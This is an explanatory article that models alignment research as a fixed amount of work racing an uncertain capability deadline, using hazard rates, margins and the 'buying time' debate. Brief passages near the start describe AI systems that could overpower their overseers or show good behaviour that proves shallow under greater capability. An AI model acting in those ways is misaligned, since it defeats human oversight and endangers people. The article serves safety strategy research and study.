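# Alignment research against a capability deadline: models with a fixed amount of work

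## The model and its terms

AI alignment research studies what AI systems are trying to do. *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the working definition that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do. Capabilities research studies how much a system can do, and much of it leaves alignment unchanged. The discussion's examples include faster and cheaper chips, and CUDA and PyTorch, software packages that programmers use to build and run neural networks.

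Some alignment researchers think their field has a deadline. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but if an AI system can overpower the people in charge of it, they may not get a second attempt. The methods for making such a system safe would then have to exist before the system does.

Methods that work on weaker systems may also fail to carry over to stronger ones. *A central AI alignment problem* argues this by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good; they could not reason about genetic fitness. Humans can, yet they still do not eat for the sake of their genes. On this view, the good behaviour trained into an AI system could likewise prove shallow just as its abilities increase sharply.

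People disagree about how much time the research needs and how much it has. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, divides the problem into stages, at each of which people need enough time to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, is far more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

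A family of simple models treats alignment as a fixed but unknown amount of research and compares the date on which researchers complete it with the date on which AI becomes dangerous. These models are most useful for the narrow question of how much risk a piece of work removes if it only makes results arrive sooner. A grant, a new hire or a better tool often does only this, because somebody would eventually produce most research results anyway.

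### Two dates and the gap between them

The *work requirement*, W, is the total research needed to make dangerous AI safe to build. Its unit is the researcher-year, one researcher working for one year.

Both "safe" and "dangerous" need careful definition. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets the goals of avoiding an AI takeover and getting the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Humanity could reach the first goal without the second by never building superintelligence. In the model, that choice would remove the deadline without completing any of W. As for "dangerous", *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* says that human alignment researchers are most directly responsible for AIs of intermediate capability, which could then help with the safety of later ones. A reader who accepts this will set W much lower than one who thinks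 people must work out by themselves how to align a superintelligence.

Research accumulates at some rate *r*, in researcher-years per year, which in the simplest case is just the number of people working. The *completion date*, S, is the date on which accumulated research first reaches W. If the rate is constant, the time to completion is W/*r*. If it varies, S is the date that satisfies

∫ *r*(t) dt = W, with the integral running from the start of the work to S.

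If the work requires 1,000 researcher-years and a field of 100 researchers starts in January 2027 with none of it done, the work takes ten years, so S is January 2037.

The *deadline*, T, is the date on which AI becomes capable enough that unfinished alignment research leads to catastrophe. The *margin*, M, is the deadline minus the completion date, T − S, and the research finishes in time if M is zero or more. If S is January 2037, a deadline in January 2039 gives a margin of two years, and one in July 2035 gives a margin of minus eighteen months. By July 2035 the field has done 850 of the 1,000 researcher-years needed, but in the basic model unfinished work does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

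An action that helps the research brings S forward by an amount δ, the *speed-up*. In the example, suppose a donor pays for one additional researcher for one year at any time before 2037. The field then has one researcher-year less work to do, which would take 100 people a hundredth of a year, so δ is about 3.65 days.

More generally, δ is approximately the work added divided by the rate *at the completion date*, which may differ from the rate when the help arrives. If a field is growing, dividing by the current number of researchers therefore overestimates the time saved. Suppose the same field starts with 100 researchers and adds 20 a year, evenly. It completes the 1,000 researcher-years in about 6.2 years, when it employs about 224 people, so the donor's researcher-year now brings completion forward by only 1.6 days.

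### The same race with thresholds

Researchers arguing online about which of their results to publish have used a simpler version of the race, without dates. In this version, capabilities and alignment are both numbers that rise as research comes out. AI becomes dangerous when capabilities reach a certain threshold, and people know how to make it safe when alignment reaches its own threshold. Nobody knows where either threshold lies. The outcome depends on which one the world reaches first.

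Suppose the rest of the world produces R units of alignment for every unit of capabilities, and a new paper contributes *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities. The paper uses up *c* units of the distance to the dangerous threshold, over which the rest of the world would have produced R × *c* units of alignment. Publishing it therefore helps if *a* is greater than R × *c*, or equivalently if *a*/*c* is greater than R. If R is 0.1, a paper that contributes 2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities displaces 1 unit of alignment, so its author should publish it.

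People discussing this lenient rule soon found problems with it. A researcher whose results are usually far better than the world's average should hold back one that only just beats it, because publishing it uses up distance to the capability deadline that the researcher's better papers could have filled. The rule also assumes that the rest of the world's ratio will stay the same. If the average path of research leads to failure and only luck could change that, a paper that speeds everyone along that path does harm because it leaves less time for a lucky change. Reaching the alignment threshold first may also be necessary but not sufficient, if alignment methods must keep improving as fast as the systems do.

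The useful case here is a paper with *c* equal to zero, which passes the test whatever R is because it brings S forward and leaves T unchanged. The version with thresholds shows only that such a paper helps. Calculating how much it helps requires adding dates to the model, with a probability for each.

### Densities, hazards and percentage points

Nobody knows the deadline T, so the model describes it with a probability distribution. F(t) is the probability that the deadline falls before date t. The research comes too late exactly when T is earlier than the completion date S, so if S is known, the risk of catastrophe is F(S). For example, if there were a 40% chance of a deadline before January 2037, a field that finished that month would face a 40% risk.

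*Probability density*, f(t), is the probability per unit of time around a date, which is the slope of F. If the density around January 2037 is 6 percentage points a year, the chance that the deadline falls in a given month around then is about 6/12, or half a percentage point. A density is not a probability, and it can exceed 100 percentage points a year. For example, a deadline certain to fall in the first half of 2037, and equally likely on each day of it, would have a density of 200 over that period. The density matters because the risk that a small speed-up removes is roughly δ times the density of T around S.

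The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To get it, divide the density by the probability that the event is still to come:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

In the illustration, the chance of reaching January 2037 without a deadline is 60%, so the hazard rate there is 6/0.6, or 10% a year. The density, 6% a year, applies to someone planning in 2026, who gives the month after completion a 0.5% chance of containing the deadline. The hazard rate applies to someone in January 2037 who knows the deadline has not yet come, and who gives the same month a chance of about 0.83%. A forecaster who quotes an annual chance of dangerous AI "if it has not arrived by then" is quoting a hazard rate, and using that number as a density overstates the value of a speed-up as seen from today.

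*Percentage points* measure the difference between two percentages, while *percent* measures a change relative to the starting value. If an action lowers the risk from 40% to 39.5%, it removes half a percentage point, or 1.25 percent of the risk. Confusing the two can greatly change a result. Cutting a risk by 10 percent removes 9 percentage points if the risk began at 90%, near MIRI's figure, but half a percentage point if it began at 5%. For very small changes, some writers use the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally final disaster). One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms.

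### What the basic model assumes

The basic model rests on five assumptions, and each is open to dispute.

1. *Alignment research is one quantity.* Every researcher-year counts the same, and an extra one brings completion forward wherever in the field it goes. This cannot be quite right if part of the research is serial work, steps that must follow one another so that more people cannot shorten them.

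2. *The rate of research is known.* For any given W, the completion date is then a single date. The obvious threat to this is automation. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers AI that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, and argues that reaching this point would let people do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster. In the example, the field has done 600 researcher-years by January 2033. If AI then multiplied its speed by ten, the other 400 would take under five months, and S would move from 2037 to the spring of 2033. A forecast of S would thus depend largely on a forecast of when such AI arrives, and the same systems could bring T forward too.

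3. *The deadline is sharp.* A sharp deadline is one at which unfinished research goes at once from harmless to catastrophic. *Continuity assumptions* describes the intuition behind it as a cliff: before the cliff are weak systems, which will not kill anyone but will not help to solve alignment either, and after it are strong systems, which could help but by default will kill. The alternative is that progress has steep stretches and no true break. On that view the danger from unfinished research would build up over a period, and being a month late would usually be less bad than being five years late.

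4. *The deadline does not react to the research.* T falls where it falls, whether the alignment researchers are nearly done or have barely begun. Policy can make this false on purpose. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes interest among industry leaders and governments in "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections in place once a model has a certain capability, and delays deployment if necessary. If developers kept such promises, slow safety work would push the deadline back. The research can also pull the deadline closer. Companies want aligned systems because such systems are more useful, as a participant in *Alignment and capabilities* remarks, so a good result in alignment may attract money and users to the technology that it was meant to make safe.

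5. *People can recognise completion.* The *declaration date*, D, is the date on which people judge the research finished, rightly or wrongly, and the basic model takes D and S to be the same day. If good behaviour in weaker systems can prove shallow in stronger ones, as *A central AI alignment problem* has it, the evidence available before the deadline may look better than it is. In the worked example, a field that declared itself finished in January 2035 and disbanded would stop 200 researcher-years short. It would then be unready however late the deadline came.

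## What finishing a month earlier is worth when the completion date is known

Suppose researchers will finish their work on a known date, s, and some help would let them finish δ earlier. The help matters only if the deadline falls between s − δ and s, because the research would then be too late without it and in time with it. If the deadline is before s − δ, the research is too late even with the help, and if it is after s, the research is in time anyway.

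The risk that the speed-up removes is therefore the chance of a deadline in that interval:

gain = F(s) − F(s − δ).

Over a short interval the density hardly changes, so the gain is about δ × f(s). In the earlier example, where the donor's researcher-year saved a hundredth of a year and the density was 6 percentage points a year, the gain is about 0.06 percentage points of risk, or 600 microdooms.

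The total risk does not appear in this formula, and it can be a poor guide to the gain. Suppose someone is sure that the deadline will fall between five and ten years from now, and thinks every day in that period is equally likely. The density is then 20 percentage points a year, so a field that would finish in year 8 lowers its risk by about 1.7 points if it finishes a month earlier. A field that would finish in year 12 faces certain catastrophe, and finishing in year 11 instead would not reduce that risk.

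So far, missing the deadline has always meant catastrophe and meeting it has always meant safety. To relax this, let *u* be the chance of catastrophe if the research is unfinished at the deadline, and *v* the chance that remains if it is finished. People might survive through luck in the first case, and in the second a developer might not bother to use the method. The total risk is

*u* × F(s) + *v* × (1 − F(s)) = *v* + (*u* − *v*) × F(s),

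so the gain from a speed-up is (*u* − *v*) times what it was before. If *u* is 90% and *v* is 10%, the donor removes 0.048 points instead of 0.06.

### A constant hazard

The simplest distribution for the deadline has a constant hazard rate *h*. The chance that the deadline has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the density is *h* × e^(−*ht*). With a hazard of 10% a year, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.51 percentage points if completion is 5 years away and 0.19 if it is 15 years away. The hazard in the month before completion is the same in both cases, but the chance of reaching that month without a deadline is 61% in the 5-year case and 22% in the 15-year case.

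The table gives the value of a month, in percentage points, for other hazards, with *u* at 100% and *v* at zero.

| Hazard per year | Completion in 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

A higher hazard can make finishing a month earlier less valuable. If the work will be completed in *s* years, the month is worth most when the hazard is 1/*s*, which is 10% a year for a field that needs ten years. At lower hazards the deadline is unlikely to fall in the month gained, and at higher ones it has probably arrived before then.

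Multiplying the time saved by the density is accurate for a speed-up of a month but not for one of several years. With a 10% hazard, finishing in year 5 instead of year 10 gains 23.9 percentage points. Multiplying five years by the density at year 10 gives 18.4, and using the density at year 5 gives 30.3. The density halfway between gives 23.6, which is close, but for a long speed-up, subtracting one value of F from the other is just as easy.

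### A plan that takes forty years

Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, worked out the same rule for any plan that would stop artificial general intelligence (AGI) from destroying the world. By AGI he means AI capable enough that it would probably take over. He concluded that starting such a plan *n* years sooner reduces the probability of ruin by roughly *fn*, where *f* is the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan would be complete. His shortest answer is that the reduction is *n*/2 or *n*/3 percent, which puts *f* between a third and a half of a percentage point a year.

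He made two simplifying assumptions: that the arrival of AGI and the progress of the plan are independent, and that without the plan ruin is certain. Readers who reject the second should scale his results down, as (*u* − *v*) does above. Since nobody knows how long a plan will take, he averaged the gain over its possible durations. If *g*(t) is the probability density of the duration, starting in year *a* instead of year *b* gains

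∫ *g*(t) × [F(t + *b*) − F(t + *a*)] dt.

He began with a case he called implausible, in which ruin has a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years. Starting *n* years sooner then lowers the probability of ruin by about *n* percentage points, multiplied by the probability that the plan takes less than 100 years.

His main example is a plan to make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. For 20 years after the method exists, they have no chance of success. They must then complete ten successive stages of inquiry, which take an average of two years each. (The total time for these stages follows an Erlang distribution.) The plan therefore takes 40 years on average. He assumed a 5% chance of ruin from AGI in each coming year, which puts the median date of ruin less than 14 years away.

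| Plan starts in | Instead of in | Yearly chance of ruin | Probability of ruin falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 5 | year 10 | 5% | 0.023 |
| year 5 | year 15 | 5% | 0.042 |
| year 10 | year 15 | 5% | 0.018 |
| year 10 | year 20 | 5% | 0.032 |
| year 10 | year 15 | 3% | 0.031 |

The first figure is slightly low, since his formula gives 0.0236. A plan that took exactly 40 years would gain 0.0225 from the same head start, so the formula for a known date accounts for nearly all of the gain. The gain per month is about 0.04 percentage points, less than a tenth of the 0.51 in the earlier example, because the deadline will probably pass long before this plan is complete.

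Benson-Tilsen thought the model was arguably optimistic, because it makes the amplified people very likely to solve alignment within 50 years. He also acknowledged that there might be no way for anyone to speed up such a plan by five or ten years.

The timelines date from August 2022, when he described a 5% yearly chance as "pretty aggressive". His own timelines were longer. In a later post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075. The results depend heavily on the timelines chosen. At a hazard of 20% a year, starting his plan in year 5 instead of year 10 would remove only 0.006 percentage points, compared with 2.4 under his assumptions.

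He addressed this difficulty in August 2026, in an *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of future children. Children need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, and he accepts that the technology is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he calculates that saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points if the yearly hazard is 5%, and still by about 1 point if it is 10%.

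At 20% the same ten years would be worth only about 0.01 points. But few people should be certain of a single hazard rate. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a hazard of 20% a year, and a 20% chance to one of 3%, should value those ten years at 1.6 points, almost all of it from the 3% case. Benson-Tilsen's claim that slow plans remain valuable therefore holds even for people who think AGI will probably come soon, unless they are nearly sure of it.

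### Delaying the deadline instead

Now suppose that completion stays at s, but somebody delays the deadline by δ. The research comes too late if T + δ < s, or equivalently if T < s − δ. The risk is therefore F(s − δ), the same as if the research had finished δ sooner. The outcome depends only on the margin, T − S, and adding a month to T increases the margin by as much as taking a month off S.

Benson-Tilsen also argues in the *FAQ* that if people have a single long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending a pause in AI development by a year. With more than one way out, the two can differ in value. Suppose either of two separate plans would be enough, and they will finish in years 10 and 12. Delaying the deadline by a year helps as much as speeding up the first plan by a year, while speeding up the second by a year achieves nothing. Someone who does not know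 which plan will finish first, or which will work at all, therefore has some reason to prefer the delay.

Unlike a speed-up, delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer, which *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes into account. If advanced AI would end another threat with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, a month's delay adds at most about 0.008 percentage points of risk. That is small compared with a gain of 0.51 points, but not compared with the 0.04 points a month from the forty-year plan.

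Bostrom (2026) finds a larger loss from delay. His working paper judges the timing of superintelligence by its effects on particular people, who will die if nothing changes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

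To increase the margin, a pause also has to let alignment research continue. If a law stopped both kinds of research for a year, T and S would each move a year later, and the margin would not change. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause wasted if people make no progress towards a lasting way out during it.

### The argument for buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should stop doing technical research and try to delay AGI instead, which they called "buying time". Their suggestions included arranging meetings and agreements between AI companies, writing papers that turn abstract arguments about danger into experiments, and building tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model. They assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

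Their first reason was that a delay gives extra time to every alignment researcher at once. A one-month delay gives a field of 100 people as much extra research time as one person working alone would have in 8.3 years.

A commenter who found this persuasive wrote it as an inequality. An average researcher who has *n* months left before AGI can contribute *n* months of work. If the same person could instead delay AGI by *m* months, and *p* people are doing alignment research, the delay adds *m* × *p* months of work. Buying time is then better if

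*m* × *p* > *n*.

With 300 researchers and ten years left, the person would need to delay AGI by more than 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

The inequality holds because delaying the deadline by a month is worth as much as finishing the work a month earlier. Adding *n* months of work to a field of *p* people brings completion forward by *n*/*p* months, so a delay is better if it is longer than that. In a growing field, *p* should be the number of researchers at completion, which favors delay even more. In the earlier example of a field that grows to about 224 people over 6.2 years, a delay of about 10 days would be worth as much as one person's work over the whole period.

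A researcher fifty times as productive as the average would have to delay AGI by 20 months to justify leaving research, compared with 12 days for an average researcher. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They advised people with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in research, and most others to consider buying time for those researchers.

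They also argued that delay is most valuable just before AGI, when the field is largest and researchers can use powerful AI assistants. They guessed that a year of research with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times a year of research in 2022.

The model can reproduce this if the assistants arrive when AI reaches a certain level of capability, whatever the date. In the earlier case, AI multiplies the field's speed by ten in January 2033. If people had slowed all AI progress by a month before then, the deadline and the assistants would both come a month later. Completion would slip by 0.9 months, so the margin would grow by only about three days. A month's pause after the assistants arrive would delay the deadline but not completion, so the margin would grow by the full month. Bostrom recommends a similar course, though for different reasons.

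In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues estimated that each hour a researcher spends on buying time would produce 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, though they said they were revising the figure. For that estimate to hold in a field of 300 people, a year of one person's effort would have to delay AGI by about two to six days, assuming the hours gained were of average quality.

They also proposed moving roughly 30% of alignment researchers into this work, which would raise its share of the field from 20% to 50%. If the estimate applied to all of those people, each year of their work would delay AGI by between 0.45 and 1.5 years. At the upper end, AGI would never arrive. The quality adjustment would lower these numbers, since some of the benefit might come from better research hours rather than additional ones. Even so, an estimate for one additional person cannot hold for 30% of the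 field, and the proposal needed to address how quickly the returns would fall.

The day after Wasil posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Linch replied that the sizes of the two fields favored doing research instead. He had heard that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers, and he guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI capabilities. On a naive calculation, buying time would then be 100 times less efficient than doing research, so a person would need to be 100 times better at it to make up the difference.

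Linch's ratio is correct if capabilities research is also a fixed amount of work and people can delay it only by removing researchers. Removing one researcher-year from a capabilities field of 30,000 delays the deadline by about 18 minutes, whereas adding one to an alignment field of 300 finishes the alignment work about 29 hours sooner.

A defender of buying time replied that the number of opponents cancels out of the comparison. That is true of the inequality, which takes the length of the delay as given, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how long a delay they can cause, which was Linch's point. Linch added that companies would gladly adopt an alignment method that placed little burden on them, while a request to stop building AGI becomes harder to win as more people want to build it. A better answer to Linch is that a delay need not come from removing workers one at a time. A safety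 test that holds up a company's release by a week affects everyone who works on that system. The factor of 100 therefore applies to recruiting people away from capabilities research and has little bearing on rules or agreements between companies.

Attempts to delay AGI can also backfire. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Larsen and colleagues that many such attempts bring AGI closer. He wrote that telling people how powerful and dangerous it will be mostly makes them want a part in building it, and that the talented people who joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped those companies go faster. He counted several ways of buying time among the best uses of his own career, but he worried about thousands of people attempting it, most of them without a detailed understanding of AI. In terms of the inequality, he expected *m* to be negative for most of them.

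Even a successful delay may change who builds AGI. If only the careful companies slow down, a less careful one may build it first and ignore the alignment methods that the delay made possible. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. He and his co-authors accepted this risk because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution at all.

In the formula for total risk, such a delay lowers F(s) but raises *v*, the danger that remains when the research is finished. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, the research will be finished in five years, *u* is 90% and *v* is 10%. A month's delay then removes 0.41 percentage points of risk, but a rise in *v* from 10% to about 10.7% would cancel that reduction.

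## What changes when the completion date is uncertain

Nobody can forecast the completion date exactly, partly because nobody knows how much a month of safety research achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a lab whose final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows. At the productivity Gan assumes, the lab would need at least 17.2 months to close that gap, even if it used all its chips for safety research. At a little over half that productivity, it would need 30 months, which is all the time the scenario allows. So S needs a probability distribution, as T already has.

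### Late by less than the speed-up

As with a known date, the help changes the outcome only if the research would otherwise have missed the deadline by δ or less. In terms of the margin M,

gain = P(−δ ≤ M < 0) ≈ δ × f_M(0),

where f_M(0) is the probability density of the margin at zero. This is true however the two dates are related. If they are independent, so that learning one would tell you nothing about the other, the density is

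f_M(0) = ∫ f_S(t) × f_T(t) dt.

The margin is almost zero when both dates fall at almost the same time *t*. The product measures how likely that is for each *t*, and the integral adds this up over all *t*. The integral is large when the two distributions overlap a lot.

The integral is also an average of the result for a known date. If the research were completed on date *s*, the help would be worth δ × f_T(s), and the integral weights each of these values by how likely that date is. Benson-Tilsen's average over the possible durations of a plan is the same calculation, in a form that also works for long speed-ups. If unfinished research might not end in catastrophe, or finished research might not prevent it, the gain is multiplied by (*u* − *v*), as before.

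The value of a speed-up is an average over possible completion dates, so it cannot exceed the value at the most favorable date. The integral is therefore at most the highest density of T. The same argument with the two dates exchanged shows that it is also at most the highest density of S.

Reliability engineers have used this calculation for decades. In their stress-strength model, a component works if its strength exceeds the stress on it, and both are uncertain. *Assessing How the Dependence Structure Affects the Reliability Parameter* (Barbiero, 2017) lists applications that include rocket motors, ceramic parts and concrete pressure vessels. *Estimation of Stress-Strength Reliability Based on KME Model* (Kavya and Manoharan, 2023) traces the idea to the statistician Birnbaum. In the alignment race, the completion date corresponds to the stress and the deadline to the strength. Engineers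 mostly want the probability that the component works, whereas the value of a speed-up is the rate at which the probability of meeting the deadline rises as the completion date moves earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose both dates follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread of such a curve, and about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. Let S have a mean of 10 years from now and a standard deviation of 4 years, and let T have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. (Economic models of research races often use exponential completion times instead.)

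If the dates are independent, the margin is normal too. Its mean is 8 − 10, or −2 years. The variances (the squared standard deviations) add to 16 + 9 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5 years.

Duke University's *Uncertainty, Design, and Optimization* (2026), a set of engineering notes, defines a "reliability index" as the number of standard deviations between the average gap and the boundary of failure. Here the index is negative (−0.4) because the average is on the failing side of that boundary. The research has a 34% probability of finishing in time.

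For a normal margin with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density at zero is

f_M(0) = φ(μ/σ) / σ, where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π).

In the example this is 0.368/5, or about 7.4 percentage points a year. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.61 points.

If researchers were certain to finish in exactly year 10, a month would be worth 0.89 points. A month is worth less when the completion date S is uncertain, because year 10 is close to the most likely deadline and many other possible completion dates are not. The table shows what a month would be worth if S were known to fall in each of several years, and how likely S is to fall within a year of each.

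| Completion in year | Value of a month if that date were known | Chance that S falls within a year of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 points | 7% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 8 | 1.11 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.46 | 17% |
| 14 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 16 | 0.03 | 7% |

Averaged over the whole distribution of completion dates, a month is worth 0.61 points. Someone who expects to learn the date tomorrow should still value a month at 0.61 points today. The value they assign tomorrow could be anything from almost nothing to 1.11 points, but its average is the same.

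Suppose the research is much further behind, with a mean completion date of year 20 and everything else unchanged. If S were certain to be year 20, a month would be worth only 0.0004 points, because the deadline would almost surely have passed long before then. If S instead has a standard deviation of 4 years, a month is worth 0.037 points, about a hundred times as much. Nearly all of that value comes from cases in which the research finishes much earlier than expected and the deadline comes later than expected, both around year 12. People working in such a field should therefore choose projects that would be useful if both dates fell around year 12, even though they expect the deadline in year 8 and completion in year 20.

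In another paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan uses "value of a month" to mean something different: the cumulative hazard that people avoid if AI progress takes a month longer. Safety knowledge in that model reduces the danger gradually and the work has no completion date, so an extra month helps even if nobody was about to finish. For labs racing at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan's figure is 8.3% of cumulative hazard, or about 2.1 percentage points of risk. This reduction in risk is more than three times the 0.61 points in the example, but it depends on assumptions that the basic model does not make about how quickly safety research reduces danger.

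### A forecast from 2022

*Safety timelines*, a 2022 post from the group Apart Research, compared two uncertain dates, the arrival of AGI and the solution to alignment. Fourteen people who met in London to discuss AI safety drew their AGI forecasts on a whiteboard. When they tried to do the same for alignment, they found that very few of them had ever thought about it. Those who gave a forecast ended at 2037.

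The post therefore gave the solution date a normal distribution centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years. It compared random draws from this distribution with draws from a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the arrival of a weak form of AGI. The solution came first 58.73% of the time, but the normal curve was only an illustration, so the decimals mean little.

The post did not calculate the benefit of a speed-up, but its assumptions limit how large it could be. It gave the completion date a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, which has a density of at most 4 percentage points a year. If the completion date and the arrival of AGI are independent, finishing a month earlier can therefore raise the chance of finishing before AGI by at most 0.33 points, whatever the forecast for AGI. The post also put the average risk of doom from AGI at 28.73%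 and assumed that a solution would remove 90% of it, so finishing a month earlier would reduce the risk of doom by at most about 0.09 points.

### When more uncertainty raises the value

Greater uncertainty spreads the probability of the margin more widely. This makes a margin near zero less likely if that was the likeliest outcome to begin with, and more likely if zero was out in the tail. In the normal case, the slope of the density with respect to σ is

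f_M(0) × (μ² − σ²) / σ³.

A little more uncertainty raises the value of a speed-up if the expected gap between the dates is larger than the standard deviation of the margin, and lowers it if the gap is smaller. In engineers' terms, the value rises if the reliability index is above 1 or below −1.

When researchers expect to finish in year 10, the gap is 2 years. Uncertainty about S raises the standard deviation of the margin from 3 to 5 years, which lowers the value of a month. When they expect to finish in year 20, the gap is 12 years, so the same uncertainty raises the value of a month. If a large change in uncertainty crosses the turning point, calculating the value before and after the change is safer.

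A month helps a field that expects to finish early as much as one that expects to finish late by the same amount. If the gap is twelve years, a month helps little in either case, though it helps more if the dates become less certain.

If the margin is normally distributed, a month is worth the most when the standard deviation equals the expected gap. It is then worth about 2 percentage points divided by the gap in years. With an expected gap of 12 years, a month is therefore worth at most about 0.17 percentage points, however uncertain the dates are.

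That limit relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Barbiero also considers the Cauchy distribution, which resembles the normal in the middle but has much heavier tails. Suppose T follows a Cauchy distribution centered on year 8, with half of its probability between years 6 and 10, about the same as in the example. If completion is certain in year 20, a month is worth 0.036 points instead of 0.0004. If it is certain in year 10, the value changes much less, from 0.89 to 0.66. A forecaster who expects a large gap should therefore put little trust in any exact figure for the value of a month, because it depends on the tail, the part of the forecast that people have thought about least.

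Researchers can also change how uncertain S is by choosing between safe projects and risky ones. In the example they are behind, so a riskier set of projects with the same average duration would improve their chances. Raising the standard deviation of S from 4 to 5 years raises the probability of finishing in time from 34.5% to 36.6%, as much as finishing about three and a half months earlier on average would. If they expected to be two years ahead, the same choice would lower the probability by the same amount.

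### When the two dates move together

A commenter on *Safety timelines* objected that the completion date and the deadline were unlikely to be independent. For example, AI might help people align AI, and new ways of looking at AGI might lead to new ideas in alignment. Either would tend to make both dates early or both late.

Correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. If the dates are jointly normal, the variance of the margin becomes

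σ_S² + σ_T² − 2ρ × σ_S × σ_T,

which in the example is 25 − 24ρ. A positive correlation narrows the margin and a negative one widens it.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of M | Chance of being in time | Value of a month, mean completion in year 10 | Value of a month, mean completion in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.1 years | 37% | 0.52 points | 0.078 points |
| 0 | 5.0 | 34% | 0.61 | 0.037 |
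| 0.5 | 3.6 | 29% | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 14% | 1.00 | below 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2% | 0.45 | below 0.0001 |

(The chances of being in time are for a mean completion date of year 10.)

A correlation of 0.5 between the completion date and the deadline makes researchers who expect to finish in year 10 less likely to be in time, because a late deadline will probably come with late research. But a month is worth more to them, because they are also more likely to miss the deadline by only a little. For those who expect to finish in year 20, the same correlation removes nine tenths of a month's value, because early research and a late deadline are much less likely to occur together.

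Anything that speeds up or slows down AI progress as a whole could produce a positive correlation between the completion date and the deadline. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. If so, rapid progress would bring both dates forward. Similarly, engineers put their stronger prototypes in harsher environments, which Barbiero cites as a reason not to assume that stress and strength are independent.

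The correlation could be negative if capability and safety research compete for the same resources. In Gan's model, a lab going at full speed puts 50% of its chips into capability research and 5% into safety research. If a government paused the capability work and the lab moved those chips to safety, then by Gan's formula it would build up safety knowledge about 2.2 times as fast. The deadline would come later and completion earlier. Fiercer competition could bring the deadline forward and delay completion by drawing chips and people out of safety work. The correlation is therefore probably negative if the main uncertainty is whether governments will intervene, but more likely positive if it is how fast AI will improve.

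Which of these is right matters a great deal, even to someone with good forecasts of each date. Barbiero gives formulas for the lowest and highest probability that a component holds when nobody knows how stress and strength depend on each other. In one of his examples, the probability is 67% if they are independent, but it could range from 35% to 96% otherwise. For the alignment example with mean completion in year 10, the bounds are 0.3% and 75%. The extremes require strange patterns of dependence, but they show how little we can infer from two separate forecasts about which date comes first.

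### Whether a project made the difference

In the earlier example, a donor paid for one researcher-year in a field of 100 people, which brought completion forward by 3.65 days. With the uncertain dates used here, that raises the probability of finishing before the deadline by about 0.074 percentage points, so the donation has a chance of roughly 1 in 1,360 of changing the outcome.

The donor would probably never find out which case was the real one. If the deadline comes first, nobody learns when the research would have been finished. Statisticians have the same difficulty with competing risks, where either of two events could happen first. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) treats the stress-strength model this way, with two hidden failure times and data that contain only the earlier one and its cause.

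If the research is finished before AI reaches the dangerous level, people may later see when AI reaches that level and learn how large the margin was. They would still have to work out when the research would have been finished without the donor's money, which depends on what everyone else would have done.

Even knowing the time between completion and the deadline would rarely show that one project mattered more than the others. If the field finished two years early, it could have lost almost 200 researcher-years and still met the deadline, so no single researcher-year was necessary. If it finished one day early, losing any researcher-year would have made it late, so the one the donor funded was no more important than the rest.

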